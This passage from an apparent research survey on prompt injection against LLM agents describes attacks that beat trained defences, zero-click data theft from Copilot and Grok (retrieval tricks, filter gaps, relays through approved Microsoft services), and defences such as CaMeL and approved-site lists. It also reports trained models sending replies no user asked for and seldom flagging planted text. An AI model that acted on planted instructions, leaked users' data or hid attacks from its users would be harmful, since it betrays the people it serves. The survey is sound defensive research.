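The successful texts show much of why the defences failed. Against StruQ and the other trained models, the attacking model mostly wrote text that read like a message from the developer. The filter for reserved tokens didn't help, because such a message can work without them. Against sandwiching, one successful text presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's request required, so repeating the request didn't stop it. A text that got past the Protect AI detector looked like an ordinary office note about a company policy, and a detector that blocked every such note would block a lot of real mail.

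Fixed test sets missed this for a simple reason. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against a defence. A test on a fixed collection $A$ estimates an average,

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} q(a)$$

but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one $a$, inside or outside the collection, for which $q(a)$ is high. Training can push the average almost to zero without changing that maximum. It is especially likely to do so when the developers trained on attacks like those in $A$, since the model may have learned what old attacks look like instead of learning whose instructions count. Nasr and colleagues add that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with something new.

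Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, for the detectors, the confidence score for each attempt. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, though an attacker can often rehearse on a copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using the attack success rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The study shows that a determined attacker could beat each of these defences, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary attackers would. They still recommend detectors as an inexpensive way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

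Their criticism of training applies to training on fixed attacks. They point out that image recognition models became meaningfully more robust when researchers generated new attacks against the model throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack the researchers generated. OpenAI has since built something closer to this by training an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

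### What the developers' figures measure

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most recent cards show continued improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but that in at least some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark.

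The rates below are for models released between February and August 2026. TechRepublic reported OpenAI's rates. Anthropic's come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from two VentureBeat articles, one on Opus 4.8 and one on Opus 4.6.

| Model | What the attacker tried | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | About 0.05% |
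| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content from tools | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks on a browser agent, no added safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |

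These figures don't support a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest figure, 0.05%, is for direct attacks, which OpenAI defines as a user's attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. The instruction hierarchy addresses this conflict, but external attackers exploit a different one. For indirect attacks, the same model's rate is about 75 times as high. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the 0.05% also measures resistance to an attacker the model had already encountered in training.

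The setting matters at least as much. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, it failed 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. Letting a model reason at length before acting can also change the result. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's failure rate in a browser was 0.5% when it reasoned this way and zero when it did not.

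Developers also report attack results differently. Some give a rate per attempt, which is the share of individual attacks that succeed, while others give a rate per scenario, which is the share of test situations in which at least one attack succeeds and is usually higher. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, and covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google made only relative claims for Gemini 3, which cannot be compared with other developers' rates.

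The best-looking result in the cards is for Opus 5 as a browser agent, with an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios with Anthropic's added safeguards and 3.7% without them. The scenarios are not a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, because real attackers look for situations that nobody tested. Even if they were, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

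### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still mean that the attacker usually gets in. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, after a hundred. An attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

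Real attempts are seldom independent. In November 2025, Gray Swan's strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independence would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (It is a coincidence that this last figure matches the one in the worked example, which started from a much lower rate.)

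The likeliest reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average over $m$ scenarios after $n$ attempts is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1 - p_i)^n$$

which can never exceed the figure that the average rate alone would give. In the extreme case, one scenario in a hundred falls to every attempt and the other 99 never fall. The rate per attempt is 1%, and after a hundred attempts the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of scenarios. The formula for independent attempts would have predicted 63%.

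Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure does better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, which is how the adaptive attacks on the 12 defences worked. A text that works on one user's assistant will probably work on many other copies of the same product, so the success rate across users can jump once an attacker finds it. But an agent that reports a suspicious email after the first attempt may give its owner time to block the sender. A single-attempt success rate doesn't capture these effects, so results for 10, 100 or 200 attempts are much more useful to a buyer.

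### Whether separating instructions from data is the right goal

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reject the assumption, shared by all the training methods above, that a model should ignore any instruction in fetched text. One of their examples is an email requesting a travel refund, which states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should take this statement into account if it is true, but acting on it may cost the company money if it is false. Classifying the statement as data rather than an instruction doesn't help the agent decide whether it is true.

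Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead propose contextual integrity, the theory of privacy on which Kim and colleagues also drew. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whose information it is, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may pass. They extend the theory from disclosing information to taking any action. If the email assistant forwards the contract, the receiver might be the company's lawyer or the stranger, and the condition might be the employee's request or a claim in the stranger's own message. Whether forwarding it is proper depends on these details, as it did for Siu and colleagues.

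On this account, a prompt injection supplies a false value for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and an invented approval falsifies the condition. This fits the attacks Nasr and colleagues found, many of which imitated the developer or cited a nonexistent policy.

From here, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests:

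1. For any action that the agent would take in a suitable context, an attacker can write text claiming that this context holds.
2. The agent cannot tell the false claim from a true one if it has no evidence beyond the text.
3. If it accepts such claims, the attack succeeds. If it rejects them, it also turns away people whose claims are true.

The same trouble can arise when the agent has every parameter right, because it must still judge whether the action serves the people affected. For example, an email may say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting. If true, this is a good reason to confirm, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to trick the agent into confirming.

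The argument depends mostly on its second step. A human clerk who receives the same forged approval can telephone the department head. Similarly, an agent that can look up the approval in a record the sender cannot edit has evidence beyond the text, so the dilemma disappears for that request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, since they call for ways to verify context. Their argument is also about whether any attack remains possible, not how many succeed. A company might let its agent confirm meetings on a stranger's word but refuse every unverified request for money, and accept that the refusals will annoy some colleagues.

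The experiments test whether current defences can judge context. They used 4,200 pairs of emails, identical apart from one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed an authority that the user had not granted, such as a company framework that had authorised the assistant in advance to send acknowledgements. In the other, it said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector for injected text, had to tell the emails apart, and scored 0.43 and 0.59. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random authority-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The test is slightly unfair because the detectors saw only the email, and whether a reply is proper depends on what the user asked for. However, people also deploy such detectors this way.

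They then gave the emails to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and to a version of it with SecAlign training. When the user had asked the agent to confirm receipt, both models replied more than 97% of the time, as they should. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither should have sent anything:

| User asked only for a summary | Replied to neutral emails | Replied to emails claiming authority |
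|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 with SecAlign training | 85.1% | 88.2% |

SecAlign training made the model much more likely to exceed what the user had asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist the wording of typical injections but taught it little about the limits of a task. The invented authority made a difference of only three or four percentage points. Most of the failure comes from the model sending replies nobody requested, a problem that would need fixing even without attackers.

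In another test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they asked both models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, using 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, but the original Llama flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. Training a model to ignore planted text can evidently also stop it from mentioning the text, in which case the employee doesn't learn that somebody is attacking the mailbox.

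The argument for continued training is that attackers' success rates against developers' models have fallen quickly. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 in May to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a further gain. Anthropic also pairs its browser agent with detectors and has human experts attack it continually, because they find creative attacks that automated systems miss. Human attackers can invent approvals and policies, so a fall in their success rate suggests that training helps against forged context as well as crude commands.

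SecAlign is also not representative of what these companies do. It trains an open model on one kind of example, while the large developers combine several methods and revise them with each release. Its failures therefore don't show that training in general makes agents worse at judging context.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5, and Anthropic calls it an active area of research. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report results that give some support to a more pessimistic view. Their automated search for attacks that falsify the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time. They also found that when a single message contained separate requests, agents applied permission for one request to another in up to 65% of cases.

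The two sides are partly measuring different things. In a developer's prompt injection test, the agent is always right to refuse what the attacker wants. The test never includes a genuine version of the same refund request, which the agent ought to act on. AgentDojo's utility scores reflect some of the harm of refusing too much, but its tasks do not pair true claims with false ones either. A test that included such pairs and gave the agent a way to check the claims would show whether training improves the agent's judgement or only makes it more suspicious.

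Training could plausibly teach an agent to check an approval before paying, or to ask the employee. It cannot put the approval record into the context window or guarantee that the agent will check every time. For actions where even a single mistake is unacceptable, developers have turned to software outside the model to decide which tool calls to allow.

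## Private data taken from deployed assistants, 2025 to 2026

Developers can still prevent the theft after an injection succeeds, because a model that obeys planted text has not yet leaked anything. The confidential price in the email assistant's contract is safe until something sends it to the stranger.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three because it reads the contract, reads the stranger's thread and can send email.

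The theft fails if any one of the three is removed. An agent with no private data has nothing worth sending. An external attacker can't instruct an agent that never reads untrusted content. An agent that can't communicate with the outside may still collect the price for the attacker, but it can't send it. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it only covers theft. An assistant that can't send anything out can still be tricked into telling the employee that the company's lawyers approved the new terms.

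The conditions also cover untrusted content that entered memory in an earlier session, and many forms of outbound communication besides email. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link. A web address can carry extra data after the site's name, and the site's server can log every address requested from it. An attacker who can read that log can therefore obtain private data by getting a program to request an address that contains it.

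| Way out | Where the data travels | What triggers the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Link | In the address behind the link | The user clicks it |
| Image | In the image's address | The program displaying the answer loads the image |
| Web request | In the address or body of the request | The model makes a tool call |
| Another tool's arguments | In the input that the tool receives and forwards | The model makes a tool call |
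| Message or public post | In its text | The model makes a tool call |

The attacks in the first two rows don't require a tool that can send data. A chatbot that only writes answers can leak data if the program that displays them loads images.

A single tool can also supply the whole trifecta. GitHub, a service for storing code, offers a tool server that let agents read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file. The server also let agents submit proposed changes, which could leak the private code.

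Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers got data out of products such as ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They can't do this when a user combines tools from several sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by first searching the employee's mailbox, files and chats, then placing the relevant passages in the context window. Only employees can use it, but anybody can email an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, used this to build an attack they called EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes. It worked as follows:

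1. The attacker emails an employee a long message containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections, but the message was worded as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot's search finds part of the attacker's message and puts it in the context window next to internal material.
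3. The planted text tells the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, which sends the data out.

The second step depends on what the employee asks. Such search systems often cut documents into chunks and represent each chunk as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They retrieve the chunks nearest to the question, so a message about one subject will seldom come up. Aim Labs repeated the instructions under headings on different office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and Copilot then retrieved the message for various questions. Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

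The last step had to get past two more safeguards. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also enforced a content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from. The attacker's site was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address passed to it. So the browser made a permitted request to Microsoft, whose server passed the data on to the attacker. Copilot normally cites the emails it uses, but the planted text included an instruction not to mention the attacker's email.

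"Zero-click" here means that the employee doesn't have to open the message or click anything. The attack still requires the employee to use Copilot, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists as an assumption. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and retrieved content. That is less than the whole mailbox, although different questions would expose different parts of it.

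Ravia doubts that a filter can reliably catch such a message, since plenty of ordinary emails ask their readers to gather documents. He proposes looking instead for what he calls an LLM scope violation, in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. This has the advantage of depending on where the text came from and not on its wording. But a real supplier who writes "please confirm the price we agreed" is also asking for inside data, so a strict rule would block legitimate work. (Aim Labs developed a product to detect scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in the diagnosis.)

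Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and image from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some settings.

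Willison's list of leaks from production systems begins two years before EchoLeak, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of attackers turning prompt injection into data theft from a production system. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only limited kinds of data.

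### Copilot and Grok in 2026

A year later, researchers got data out of Copilot by a similar route. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click on a link and could take emails, login codes, meeting details and private files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The address contained the attacker's instructions, and Copilot treated them as the user's own prompt, so a defence based on trusting the user's messages but not fetched content would not have helped.

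An image request carried the data out through Bing's image search, as Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* explains. Microsoft's content security policy allowed requests to Bing, as it had to Teams. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw on its servers too.

Attackers could get data out of Grok, xAI's assistant, even more simply. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page containing encrypted text, the means to decrypt it and an instruction to do so. A filter that only reads text cannot decipher the encrypted part, but Grok can run code, so it decrypts the text and follows the instructions in it. These tell Grok to put the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all the user's prompts from the conversation into a web address and open it. Grok did this without asking the user or showing a warning.

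Adversa AI attribute the attack's success partly to the model treating the output of code it has just run as more trustworthy than text from a web page. This is plausible, but they leave open whether a weaker encoding would also have got past the filters, so it's unclear how much the encryption contributed. It's easier to establish that an outbound control was missing, since Grok opened an address containing the user's private data and nothing stopped it.

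Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The flaw was still exploitable the next day, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). Microsoft was also slow to fix CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let a web page plant instructions in the user's stored memory. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more attack methods, together called ReLeak.

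These disclosures show that a theft was possible on a particular product at a particular time. Nobody can use them to calculate how often thefts happen, because researchers choose which products to attack and mostly publish the attacks that work. Severity scores measure potential harm, and they can differ for the same flaw. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

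The absence of known victims is also weak evidence. In an EchoLeak theft, the employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and the data would have left through a Microsoft service. Microsoft can search its own records for such requests, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

### Leak rates in experiments

Experiments have measured rates of data theft, though in artificial setups. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that automatically fetch any link mentioned in a conversation. The harness puts the page's title, description and text into the context window, including parts a human visitor never sees. Their test assistant ran on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its context contained a secret, such as a password-like key for another service, and the user always asked for a summary of the page.

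Lan and colleagues planted instructions in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description, the body or the text of links. The assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The assistant sent data to the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

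In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. Testers who checked only the model's answers would have missed nearly all of these leaks, so safety tests also need to record network traffic.

Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The success rate fell from 99% to 77%, and the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The exact size of the second drop is doubtful because Lan and colleagues report only 16% for the first three requests together, which is impossible if the first request alone reached 26%.

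Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secret in plain view and using a system prompt that only explained how to call tools. They argue that larger models might leak more because such models follow instructions better, but they didn't test this. The low attack success rates that developers reported for their 2026 models suggest that stronger models can also be much better at ignoring planted text.

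The assistant in that experiment had a general tool for making web requests. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a leak through a tool's arguments, the data a model supplies when it calls the tool. The attacker publishes a malicious tool and waits for users to install it. This requires more cooperation from the victim than an email does, but the attacker needs no access to the victim's conversation.

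A tool's code normally receives only its arguments, so the attack has to make the agent choose the tool and then copy its context into those arguments. Jia and colleagues trained a model to write tool names and descriptions that make the agent do both. The descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the agent's work and imply that it needs the information to function correctly, without openly telling the agent to leak anything.

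Training used 800 simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and three to five harmless tools. A description earned nothing if the agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose it, the reward rose with the amount of context that the agent passed along. Jia and colleagues measured the match as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(C, A)}{\max(|C|, |A|)}$$

where $C$ is the true context, $A$ is the text in the arguments, and lengths are in words or tokens. $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so an exact copy scores 1.

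They then tested the tools on 200 new simulated users. With Qwen-3-8B, the agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. When the agent chose the tool, its copies of the request scored 0.99 on average and its copies of the history 0.85. On GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, which they had not used in the training, selection rates ranged from 56% to 85%.

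The rate was much lower in a real product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the copies scored 0.77. It had 20 tools to choose from, several times as many as most of the simulated users had. The selection rate in the simulations also fell when more tools competed, so the result doesn't show whether the lower rate came from greater caution or from the larger number of alternatives.

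Detectors missed between 97% and 100% of 200 malicious tool descriptions. Many legitimate tools also need the user's request, so the wording of a malicious description may contain little that a detector could flag.

StruQ and SecAlign, the training methods described earlier, did better. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when the target was the user's request, they cut the malicious tool's selection rate from 43% to 8% and 10%. Jia and colleagues think this is mainly because the training damaged the model's general ability to use tools. Their figures only partly support that explanation. The trained models did write worse arguments, but they chose the correct tool almost as often, 15% and 17% of the time compared with 18% before training. The original model was so poor at choosing tools that the test is weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave. Meta SecAlign, the newer version, gave almost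 no protection.

### Keeping private data out of the window

Classifiers and training reduce the chance that a model obeys planted text. A defence can also be judged by what an attacker could still obtain if the model did whatever the attacker asked. Removing data from the context window does well on this test, because the model can't reveal data it doesn't have and can't fetch.

AirGapAgent, a design by Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), is an early version of this approach. They considered an assistant that holds a user's personal details and deals with outside parties, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant needs a name, a phone number and perhaps a dietary restriction, but not the rest of the user's medical history. In their attack, the outside party invents a situation in which sharing everything would seem reasonable, such as one where the assistant has to reveal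 the user's data to save Earth from an alien invasion.

AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and decides which details the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and receives only those details. If $t$ is the task, $U$ the user's data and $z$ the outside party's message, the minimiser $m$ and the conversational model $f$ compute

$$U_t = m(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = f(z, t, U_t).$$

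The message $z$ doesn't appear in the first equation, so an attacker can deceive $f$ completely and still obtain nothing outside $U_t$. With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary assistant protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% under attack. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. Any remaining leaks come from the minimiser's mistakes, such as including a detail that a restaurant doesn't need.

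Bagdasarian and colleagues found that this protection slightly reduced usefulness in tests on invented profiles, where every detail had a neat label and each conversation was one question and one answer. Real mailboxes are messier, and an agent often needs other data partway through a task. In their design, only the user can approve such a change of context. Minimisation also can't protect data that the task requires, so the confidential price would be in $U_t$ when the email assistant compares the contract with the thread.

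Access permissions are another way to keep data out. Many services store data for several customer organisations, called tenants, in one system, and one tenant's secrets must not appear in another's answers. Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested this in *AgentSecBench* by putting documents from two tenants in the same context window. The user asked about one tenant, while the other tenant's document contained a secret code and an instruction to reveal it. They counted a leak whenever the exact code appeared in the answer.

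With no defence, the models leaked the code in 19% of cases. Putting delimiters around the untrusted text raised the rate to 56%, and a filter for suspicious wording lowered it to 13%. Removing the code before the model read the context reduced the rate to zero. The code was removed because the user had no right to the other tenant's data.

These percentages come from only eight cases on each of two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The increase with delimiters is a difference between 3 and 9 leaks out of 16, which chance could plausibly explain. The zero doesn't depend on the sample in the same way. If a defence removes the secret before the model reads the context in a share $c$ of cases, the overall leak rate is

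$$R = (1 - c)\,p_{\text{open}} + c\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

where $p_{\text{open}}$ is the leak rate when the secret remains visible and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the rate when it does not. Delimiters leave $c$ at zero, so everything depends on the model's behaviour. The permission check made $c$ equal to 1, and the model could then reveal the code only by inventing it, which is extremely unlikely for a long random code. This reasoning requires the system to know which tenant owns each document. It also covers only exact copies of the secret, because a paraphrase elsewhere in the context could still leak.

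Alpay and Alpay found no loss of usefulness from the permission check, though they measured usefulness only by whether answers contained expected words. The check did not protect integrity. In a separate test where a tool result named a forbidden action, models with only this defence selected that action every time.

A service can apply the same permission check earlier, during the search, so that forbidden documents never reach the harness. At either stage, the check protects people from other people's agents but does little against theft through their own. According to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so SearchLeak could expose anything the victim was entitled to read, and a permission check would have approved all of it.

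### Closing the way out

When the agent needs both the private data and the stranger's text, the remaining option is to restrict where data can go. Lan and colleagues compared this with defences that rely on the model, testing each defence 30 times against the version of their attack that had succeeded every time.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
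|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved sites | 100% | 0% |

The harness refused the requests because the attacker's site was not on the list of approved sites, and it would have refused them however persuasive the planted text was. The list did nothing to stop that text from deceiving the model. The 0% result follows from choosing an attacker whose site was plainly not approved, so it is not an estimate of how well such lists work in general.

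Lan and colleagues also tried filters that searched outgoing requests for secrets. No data got out, but the results are hard to interpret because the model's attempts also fell, from 100% to 23% with one filter and to zero with another. A filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't affect how often the model tries to make them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious requests when a filter is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about the filter. A filter may also miss a secret that the model has re-encoded or sent in pieces.

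A list of approved sites prevents a fully deceived model from leaking data only if the attacker can't receive data through any site on the list. This condition failed in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because Teams and Bing were approved and could forward requests. It also fails for any approved site where strangers can read what the agent posts, such as a public code repository. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can take over a legitimate site or exploit one that redirects visitors elsewhere. Developers therefore have to check what each approved service does with a request, as well as who owns it.

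The restriction also has to cover every route by which data can leave. Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian, leaked project records and internal documents even though the organisation had controls on web search, according to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. A malicious tool of the kind Jia and colleagues studied creates a similar gap. If the tool runs on its publisher's server, the data leaves as soon as the agent calls the tool, so approving the tool also means allowing data to be sent to that server.

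Strict lists hinder an agent whose job is to browse the web or write to new people. A developer can have such an agent ask the user before it contacts a new destination. This can work even when the model is fully deceived, if ordinary software controls the confirmation step and shows what will actually be sent. Adversa AI recommends displaying the request's complete arguments, with the real data filled in. A summary written by the model is not enough, because the attacker may have dictated it too.

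The program must also make sure that the approval came from the user. In July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start one of the built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by imitating a user's click. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant could then read the user's Gmail, and did so silently if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". The victim must have installed the malicious extension, so this attack assumes a more powerful attacker than one who can only send an email.

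Even when a click is genuine, confirmation depends on the user's judgement. Lan and colleagues point out that having to approve every request removes much of the benefit of an agent, and that few users can tell whether a request described as a connection test is legitimate. Confirmation is more practical when requests are rare and easy to understand. The employee would probably notice the confidential price in a draft addressed to the supplier, but might easily miss it inside a long web address. One way to ask the user less often is information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and stops only the requests that would send secret data to someone who should not have it.

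## System designs that limit what untrusted text can cause, 2025 to 2026

Information-flow control is one of several designs whose developers assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model. They change the software around the model to limit the resulting damage. A list of approved sites already limits where web requests can send data. The newer designs extend such limits to every tool call, including calls that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

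### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model reads the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller passes values between them under names such as VAR1 and never shows the privileged model the text that a name stands for.

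If the employee asks the email assistant to summarise the supplier's thread, the privileged model has the controller fetch the thread as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise it as VAR2, and display VAR2. A planted request to forward the draft contract reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer must come from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked it against the list.

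Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could still use the summary to trick the employee, for example into pasting a block of encoded private data into the attacker's website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a more basic flaw, which is that an attacker can do harm by choosing one of a tool's arguments, even without choosing the tool. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the company's lawyer, whose address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If a stranger has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the stranger's address, and the privileged model will send the contract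 there without seeing the address.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which the same researchers published in March 2025, deals with this flaw by recording where each value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare the draft contract with the supplier's thread and email the differences to Maria in accounts.

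1. The privileged model receives this request and no other text. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python, along these lines:

```
contract = read_file("draft contract")
thread = read_thread("supplier")
differences = ask_quarantined("List the differences", contract, thread)
send_email(recipient=directory("Maria"), body=differences)
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It attaches tags, which CaMeL's developers call capabilities, to each value, recording its source and who may read it.
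3. The quarantined model reads the contract and the thread and returns a list of differences. The list inherits the tags of both.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The company's policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient may read the body. Maria's address comes from the company directory, and if she may read both documents, the email goes out.

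A planted request to forward the contract to the stranger doesn't affect the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything opened the thread. If the employee had asked the assistant to use an address from the thread, the address would carry the thread's tag, and the interpreter would pause for the employee's approval.

The policy in this example doesn't protect the accuracy of the list. Planted text could make the quarantined model leave out a difference or add that the company's lawyers have approved the new terms. The stranger could also state a false price in the thread, with no instruction, and Maria would receive it from a colleague she trusts. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

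Narisetty and colleagues also report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

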